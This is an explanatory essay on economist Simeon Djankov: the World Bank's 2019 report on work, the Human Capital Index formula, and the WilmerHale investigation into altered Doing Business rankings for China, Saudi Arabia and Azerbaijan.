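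The case for wider social protection is stronger. In developing countries, eight people in ten received no social assistance and six in ten worked informally without insurance. Pension and sickness schemes run through employers cannot cover self-employed workers such as street traders. The team therefore proposed a guaranteed social minimum and basic insurance that would not depend on a job contract, with the poorest covered first. They considered a universal basic income too expensive for emerging economies.

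One of the overview's charts fits awkwardly with Djankov's earlier work, which had linked heavy entry rules to large unofficial economies. The chart uses Doing Business data to show that starting a firm became much quicker and cheaper in 103 emerging economies between 2005 and 2017, yet informality stayed high, according to the accompanying text. In Peru, whose red tape had helped inspire Doing Business, it remained at about 75% for 30 years. Simpler rules may have reduced informality while other forces increased it, but the figures still count against the expectation that deregulation would bring most traders into the formal economy.

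The overview puts the cost of the whole programme at 6–8% of GDP and lists ways to pay for it:

| Source of revenue | Where | Possible yield (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient tax systems | Sub-Saharan Africa | 3–5 |
| A more uniform VAT with fewer exemptions | Costa Rica, Uruguay | more than 3 |
| Property taxes | Middle-income countries | 3 |
| Property taxes | Poor countries | 1 |
| Carbon pricing | China, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia | more than 6 |

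For a poor African country, better tax collection and property taxes together would raise 6% at most, which barely reaches the low end of the estimated cost. Excise taxes on tobacco and sugar could raise some more. Anner and colleagues object that such taxes fall hardest on the low-paid, and that the plan shifts from employers to the state the cost of protecting workers.

A programme on this scale could still fit under the cap on public spending of 40% of GDP that Djankov had wanted as finance minister, because many poor countries spend far less than that. The team also preferred closing exemptions and collecting existing taxes to raising rates, which is close to the usual case for a flat tax.

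He was less careful about tax havens. He told Khosla that the profits and gains the very rich hide there come to about 6–8% of global GDP a year, enough to pay for health and education if shared out. The overview estimates that governments lose $100–240 billion a year in tax to corporate avoidance, which is less than 0.3% of global GDP. The draft's figure of about 8% refers to the total stock of assets sheltered in havens. A government can tax that wealth or the income from it, but it can't spend the whole stock every year.

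### The Human Capital Index

The World Bank launched the Human Capital Index with the report, covering 157 economies. It estimates how productive a child born today will be as an adult, compared with a child who gets full health and a complete education. The index multiplies three parts:

index = survival × school × health

Survival is the share of children who live to the age of five. The school part starts with the years of school a child can expect by 18, up to a maximum of 14, and reduces them if pupils learn little:

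learning-adjusted years = expected years × (test score / 625)

school = e^(0.08 × (learning-adjusted years − 14))

A score of 625 stands for advanced attainment in international tests. The 0.08 reflects research that finds that an extra year of school raises earnings by roughly 8%. Health combines the share of 15-year-olds who can expect to reach 60 with the share of children whose growth is not stunted. Where a country has no figures for stunting, the Bank uses adult survival alone:

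health = e^(0.65 × (adult survival − 1))

The Bank's 2018 figures for Bulgaria work out like this:

| Part | Figures used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 99% of children reach five | 0.99 |
| School | 12.9 years, test score 498, so 10.3 learning-adjusted years | 0.743 |
| Health | 87% of 15-year-olds reach 60 | 0.919 |

The product of these is 0.68, so a Bulgarian child could expect to be 68% as productive as she might have been. If every child stayed in school for the full 14 years but learned at the same rate, the index would rise by about 0.05. If test scores reached 625 with no extra schooling, it would rise by about 0.16. A minister could therefore raise the score more by improving lessons than by keeping pupils in school longer.

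The formula assumes that schooling raises earnings equally everywhere and that the adult will find work that uses her skills. The unemployed graduates of the Middle East show that the second assumption does not always hold. The overview also projects that better-educated workers could add 1.4% to annual growth over 50 years if a country climbed from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the index, though no country has yet tested this.

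Djankov co-directed the report that introduced the index, but the formula is the work of Aart Kraay, a World Bank economist on the report's core team, who set it out in a 2018 working paper. *Measuring human capital using global learning data*, which Djankov wrote with Noam Angrist, Pinelopi Goldberg and Harry Patrinos, appeared in *Nature* in 2021 and puts test results from 164 countries and territories on a common scale. The school part of the index uses test scores of this kind. Some biographies call Djankov one of the index's creators and cite the *Nature* paper, rather than Kraay's, as the study that describes how it works.

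The index had a similar purpose to Doing Business. The team thought governments neglected children's health and learning partly because voters could not see the results, and hoped a published number would embarrass governments into acting. The index should be harder to game than a ranking based on questionnaires about the law, because it uses test scores, which a government cannot raise by amending a registration form.

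### The dispute over labour rules

Djankov and Saliola published drafts of the report as they wrote it. They said on the Bank's blog that a new version would go online every Friday, and invited readers to tell them if the team was heading down a dead end. Many readers did, mostly about the chapter on protecting workers.

The April draft described the minimum wage as a weak tool for guaranteeing a decent living and suggested lower rates for young first-time workers. It called profit sharing "an attractive alternative" for large firms. It proposed simpler dismissal procedures, a move from severance pay towards unemployment benefits and individual savings accounts, and one basic employment contract with a short list of protections. Its recent examples of flexibility included Britain's zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work.

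Trade unions and campaign groups responded with a joint letter, published by the Bretton Woods Project (2018), which monitors the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They warned of extensive deregulation and complained that the Bank had not consulted properly before publishing the draft. The International Trade Union Confederation saw the draft as a return to the early editions of Doing Business, whose "employing workers" indicator had rewarded weak job protection.

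The draft started from the fact that labour law covers only formal workers. A rule that makes it hard to dismiss a bank clerk in Lagos does not protect the hawker outside, and may discourage the bank from hiring him. In low-income countries, minimum wages averaged 85% of the value a worker produces, compared with 30% in high-income countries, so they could plausibly keep people out of formal jobs. The draft also made flexibility conditional on better social protection, which some of its critics overlooked.

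The draft's evidence was too weak for its recommendations. It conceded that labour regulation has a limited effect on overall employment except where the law is very strict. It relied instead on a correlation between strict dismissal rules and slow adoption of technology, which has the same weakness as the cross-country work behind Doing Business. Anner and his colleagues cite contrary research, which found that strict dismissal laws encouraged innovation because employees could take risks without fearing for their jobs.

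The final report is more cautious than the draft about loosening labour rules. The draft said it was "important to give firms more flexibility" if the law already required notice. The final report said that firms "could be given more flexibility" and added the conditions that workers have adequate income protection and that the law punish discrimination effectively. The draft had presented looser labour rules as a first step towards cheaper hiring, but the final overview puts better protection first, followed by changes to labour law "where appropriate". The overview also calls creating formal jobs the best policy and links it to the decent work agenda of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards.

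The changes did not satisfy the critics. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's vision of work leaves it isolated from the international community* (2018) reports that Oxfam said the report's central rationale was still deregulation, which it called discredited. Anner, Pons-Vignon and Rani argued that most governments would hear only the half of the message that employers liked. Rani works at the ILO but wrote in a personal capacity.

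The Bank's side responded, but not to that point. Michal Rutkowski, the senior director for social protection and jobs, who had advised the team, said that the poorest and informal workers needed protection that only governments could provide, according to Devex's *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work*. Djankov similarly told Khosla that the existing system works only in a rich economy with formal jobs.

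Both were right about who needed help. But a parliament can weaken dismissal rules quickly, while a social insurance system takes years to build and is part of a programme that the report estimated would cost at least 6% of GDP. The safeguard was to build the insurance system before weakening the rules, which the Bank could recommend but not enforce.

### The forecast and generative AI

Djankov and Saliola wrote four years before the release of ChatGPT, when automation mostly meant industrial robots and software for routine office work. Research on generative AI is therefore a harder test of their forecast.

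Evidence from 2025 supported their view on total employment. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of jobs in the United States had changed only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than over the same length of time after the arrival of computers and the internet. Much of the change was under way before ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

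Young workers fared worse in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen based on American payroll records. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The analysis allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, but other causes, such as a general slump in technology hiring, are hard to exclude completely.

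The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and the American data run to mid-2025, so none of these studies measures the effect of the more capable systems released since. Djankov was reassured in 2018 by his premise that technology was spreading no faster than before, but slow adoption is no longer a safe assumption. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas only about 20% had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model. Trying a chatbot is, however, a much smaller step than reorganising a company around one.

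His advice on skills has held up less well than his forecast about jobs. The overview predicted that machines would take over routine work that could be codified but lag behind people in reasoning and dealing with others. Yet young people's employment fell in occupations such as programming, which is largely problem-solving, and customer service, which is largely conversation. Early health care and good primary schools would still be worth paying for, since a child who cannot read will struggle in any labour market. It is much less clear that advanced cognitive skills will protect graduates from automation.

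## The investigation into altered Doing Business data

In September 2021, investigators working for the World Bank concluded that Djankov had helped to alter country data in the 2018 and 2020 editions of Doing Business. He denied any part in the 2018 changes and said that some of the 2020 changes had made the report more accurate.

The case began with complaints from staff. In June 2020, a few months after Djankov left the Bank, eight members of the Doing Business team reported irregular changes to the new management of the research department. The Bank suspended the next edition in August and published corrections in December. According to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (2020), they changed the results as follows:

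| Edition | Economy | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | 78th | 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Top improver | Not top improver |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Outside the top ten improvers | In the top ten improvers |

An internal World Bank audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), counted 112 changes made to three editions after the drafts had circulated within the Bank for comment. Nine had no properly documented reason, the same nine that staff had reported. Three concerned China, three Azerbaijan, two Saudi Arabia and one the United Arab Emirates. The project collected about 490,000 data points a year, so nine bad figures hardly affected its overall accuracy. The way they came about was more serious. Of the 15 staff the auditors interviewed,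 nine said they had come under direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so.

At that point the World Bank (2020) still planned to publish another edition and had not said who was responsible. In January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out.

### What the investigators examined

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reported the findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, usually called the WilmerHale report. The team collected about five million documents, reviewed the 80,000 most likely to be relevant and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They could not recover data from staff phones because the Bank wipes them when employees leave or upgrade.

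The investigators did not check the Doing Business data themselves, and relied on the Bank's earlier reviews to conclude that the changes were improper. Their published report also dealt only with "Board officials", such as the Bank's former president Jim Yong Kim and its former chief executive Kristalina Georgieva. It describes Djankov's actions at length but does not rule on whether he broke the Bank's staff rules, because a second inquiry was to cover possible misconduct by staff.

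### China in the 2018 edition

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The Economist's *How World Bank leaders put pressure on staff* explains that the United States and Japan wanted China to accept a smaller increase in its contribution, and so in its votes, than the size of its economy warranted. The Bank's leaders therefore had a strong reason to keep the Chinese government happy. Chinese officials had complained for months that China's ranking of 78th did not reflect their reforms, and the new draft ranked it 85th. China's score had risen, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

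Machen and colleagues describe several attempts to avoid China's drop in the ranking. On 17 October, aides to Kim asked the Doing Business managers to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted it to 70th. One aide then asked about adding Macao, for which the team had no data. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction to improve the ranking. The investigators found no proof that he had directly ordered improper changes.

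Georgieva took over on 18 October and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong's data. A manager suggested counting only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of averaging them, but applying that rule to every country with two cities would have raised the scores of China's competitors too. On 19 October the senior director of the research department advised publishing the real figures and explaining why China had slipped.

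Later that day, according to the investigators, a Doing Business manager learned that Georgieva had asked Djankov, then her adviser, to guide the report to publication. He and a small group of managers looked for figures they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries' results. They chose three, on business registration, credit and taxes. The Economist reports that they stopped counting two of the steps in starting a firm (opening a bank account and obtaining financial invoices) and undid an earlier correction to China's score for creditors' legal rights. The three changes added nearly a point to China's score and returned it to 78th place. When a manager sent the changes to Djankov, he replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication."

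Djankov told the investigators he had played no role in revising the report. He said he did not remember the email and could not explain why he would have been approving data changes or publication. He also said he had been in London for most of the period. Georgieva denied asking him to get involved.

The investigators did not believe either of them on this point. The senior director and the Doing Business managers all said that Djankov had been involved, and emails supported their accounts. The Bank's access records also showed that he was in its Washington offices shortly before publication. The same records suggest that he missed the 17 October meeting with Kim's aides, although he was invited, so the evidence against him starts on 19 October.

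The managers had made the changes and had an obvious interest in pointing to someone more senior. But the email does not depend on their memories, and it shows that Djankov played some role, though it does not prove who asked him to step in. Romer argues in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that an outside adviser could have authorised publication only on Georgieva's behalf. Djankov may have exceeded his authority, but other evidence suggests that Georgieva knew what had happened. The senior director said she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism". She also went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy, and could not recall why she had needed to go in person.

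One manager argued that the three figures were open to "reasonable question", and experts disagreed about the Chinese credit law. But the Bank's review in December 2020 found that neither the project's method nor new information justified the changes. Even if each change had been defensible, the search was biased because the group looked only for doubtful figures whose revision would help China.

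### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the 2020 edition

By 2019 Djankov was a director in the research department, with authority over Doing Business. That August the team's draft list of top improvers put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Machen and colleagues found that in September he told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. As a manager recalled, his reason was that Jordan was under economic and social strain and the report would not be credible with Jordan at the top.

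He first sent an employee to Jordan to check some of its reforms. The employee reported that the data were correct, so the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia's standing instead. On 30 September they gave it an extra point for its treatment of debts and cut the recorded time for complying with its new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so its figure changed too.

Djankov said the push had come from two senior officials responsible for the Middle East and North Africa, who told him that Jordan's first place could not be right. One of them had been Kim's chief of staff during the changes to China's data. Both denied suggesting that Jordan should lose its place.

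Djankov's account has some support. A manager remembered him telling her, after he had met the two officials, that they wanted Jordan displaced. So he was already blaming them in 2019, well before he was investigated. But she knew only what he had told her, and the officials' involvement would not excuse him. He had the authority to refuse, and an employee he had sent to check Jordan's figures had just told him they were sound.

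The investigators thought the likely aim was to reward Saudi Arabia, which was spending heavily on advice from the Bank, including advice on the reforms that Doing Business measured. They also noted that Djankov had predicted large gains in the country's results in a speech there that January, and that he and Saudi officials were discussing a revival of the Reformers Club, a gathering to honour the countries that had reformed most.

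The evidence for this part of the case is weaker than the evidence on China. The investigators inferred Djankov's motive from circumstances and cited no document in which he stated it. Honest doubts about Jordan would explain why he had its data checked, but not the raising of Saudi Arabia's score after the check found no errors.

### Azerbaijan and the missing rulebook

Djankov had the opposite concern about Azerbaijan, that its results were too good. In August 2019 he told the team to examine the country's data because he suspected the government of influencing the local experts who answered the questionnaires. The team confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but the final report left out reforms on three topics, which lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the top improvers.

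Djankov told the investigators that a Doing Business manager had made the decision. They did not find this credible, because the manager and several other staff said the order came from Djankov. He also said that leaving the reforms out was correct and consistent with the "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let the team hold back suspect reforms. Other staff said they knew of no such established rule. One manager recalled that the team had once frozen Uzbekistan's data, but only after a joint decision with several senior officials.

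He also brought forward a change to how the report scored protection of minority investors. A team member had proposed it for a later edition, after consultation with governments. According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov introduced it within weeks, after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. It also lowered many other countries' scores. He told them that the change had made the report more accurate, but admitted that he might have been wrong not to inform governments first.

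The Bank's managers later agreed with him about the method itself, calling the change "technically sound" in their response to the 2020 audit. They said it was consistent across countries but had been made too late and with too little consultation. Machen and colleagues likewise wrote that some of the changes he ordered were "plausibly justifiable". Staff told them that Bank policy forbade announcing and applying a new method in the same cycle, but nobody could produce a written rule.

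Djankov has his best defence in the case of Azerbaijan. If the government had coached the people answering the questionnaires, their answers might well have agreed with one another and passed an internal check, so a director who suspected coaching had good reason to be cautious. But he could have sought new respondents or explained publicly why he was leaving reforms out. Staff thought he had a personal animus against the country. That is harder to dismiss because he rushed in the investor change after learning that Azerbaijan would lose by it, which makes the change suspect even if the method was good.

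### Fear on the team and the sale of advice

Nearly every Doing Business employee who spoke to the investigators described working under Djankov as deeply problematic or worse. Some called him a "bully" who managed "by terror and intimidation". They said he told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Consultants on short contracts feared losing their jobs and, in some cases, their right to stay in the United States. Permanent staff said they were demoted or passed over for promotion because they refused to do what he wanted.

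The published report includes no reply from Djankov to these accounts, and the witnesses are anonymous, so outsiders can't check individual stories. Still, so many witnesses agreed that their accounts are hard to dismiss. The internal auditors had separately found a fear of retaliation, although they did not name Djankov, and the team went to management only after he had left. His management style explains less of what happened in 2017, when staff believed that the orders came from the top of the Bank and were afraid to challenge its president or chief executive.

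Many of those interviewed also raised the conflict of interest in paid advisory services. The Bank earned money by advising governments on reforms and then published a ranking that showed whether the advice had worked. After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve China's results. Doing Business staff said that colleagues who advised governments lobbied them to recognise those governments' reforms.

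Machen and colleagues warned that this could look like a "pay-to-play scheme", but they did not find that any government had bought a better rank. The Bank had by then stopped Doing Business employees from advising on the indicators they measured. It still had an interest in showing its clients good results, a conflict that any manager in Djankov's post would have faced.

### The end of Doing Business

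The World Bank (2021) released the findings on 16 September and ended Doing Business the same day. Oxfam, a long-standing critic of the rankings, welcomed the decision. The Economist thought ending them was perhaps inevitable but a pity, because they had made leaders want to cut red tape. Both views fit the evidence on altered data, which concerned the Bank's honesty more than the value of the reforms.

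Taiwan News reported that Djankov could not be reached immediately for comment. He does not appear to have published a detailed response to the findings since, in English or Bulgarian, and his answers to the investigators remain the fullest statement of his defence. The LSE and the Peterson Institute, where he held posts that year, do not appear to have commented publicly on his role either. In *The dark side of sensitive statistics*, Wade (2021), an LSE professor writing in his own name, was sympathetic to the economist Jeffrey Sachs's defence of Georgieva but argued that the Bank should tighten how it produces sensitive statistics.

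Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2019, rejected the findings about her. She told IMF staff that she had never pressured anyone to manipulate data, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Kristalina Georgieva denies allegations of exerting pressure in favor of China*. In October the IMF's executive board heard from both her and the WilmerHale lawyers and kept her in office. Shalal and Lawder report in *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims* that the board said the information it reviewed did not conclusively demonstrate that she had played an improper role. The US Treasury said the investigation had raised legitimate concerns, but that there was no basis for replacing her without more direct evidence.

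Georgieva took this to mean that the board had found the allegations unfounded, which goes further than the board's wording. The decision has little bearing on Djankov's case. The board was judging whether the evidence was strong enough to remove the head of the IMF, and there was no proof that Georgieva had given the order, whereas in Djankov's case there was an email approving the result.

Crutsinger and Kurtenbach's *IMF board confident about leader despite data-rigging claims* reported that the inquiry into staff conduct was still running in October 2021. Its report was to go to the Bank's human resources department, not the board, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021). The Bank does not appear to have published the outcome, so the public record has detailed findings about what Djankov did but no decision on whether it was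 misconduct or on any penalty.

### The earlier complaint about Chile

In January 2018, when he was still the Bank's chief economist, Romer had complained about the rankings, chiefly Chile's. The Center for Global Development recounts that changes of method had lowered Chile's rank under the Socialist president Michelle Bachelet and raised it under her conservative successor. The *Wall Street Journal* article that reported his comments gave the impression that he suspected political bias.

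Romer withdrew that suggestion within days. In *My Unclear Comments about the Doing Business Report*, he wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation, and that the Bank had changed its methods for solid reasons but explained them badly. Meanwhile, less than three months after the changes to China's data, Georgieva wrote to Chile's finance minister that it was "unfortunate" that he had questioned the rankings, and that the Bank's management did not share his view, according to the Center for Global Development.

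Romer later argued, correctly, that the WilmerHale findings confirmed his concern about how easily people inside the Bank could manipulate the rankings. But the findings do not show that anyone rigged Chile's results, which the investigators did not examine. A change of method can unfairly alter a country's ranking without anyone intending it, and this may be all that happened in Chile's case.

### Business Ready and Djankov's alternative

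The Bank soon began work on a replacement called Business Enabling Environment (BEE), which Devex covered in *World Bank’s scandal-hit ‘Doing Business’ seeks redemption with revamp*. The Bank later renamed it Business Ready. The first edition came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies, about a quarter as many as the last Doing Business report.

Business Ready separately scores a country's written rules, the public services that help firms follow them, and how smoothly the process works in practice. The practical scores draw partly on surveys of firms, so a government should gain less from changing a law if firms notice no difference. Rules that protect workers or the environment can also earn points, whereas Doing Business mostly counted the cost to the firm. The Bank publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can check the scores, which is close to what the WilmerHale investigators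 had recommended.

There is no overall ranking, so a senior official can no longer ask staff to move China up seven places. Governments may still care about individual scores, though, and the Bank still sells them advice.

In 2022, Djankov proposed his own alternative, *Doing Business 2.0*, through the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada. Like Business Ready's surveys of firms, his plan to check reforms against administrative records was meant to address the gap between law and practice.

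Publishing such an index outside the Bank would free it from the Bank's shareholders and advisory business. But a single manager could still overrule the staff, as the investigators found Djankov had done in 2019, so a private index would need outside checks and written rules on data changes as much as the Bank did. A think tank that campaigns for lighter regulation would also have to persuade critics that its preferences did not decide what counted as a good score.
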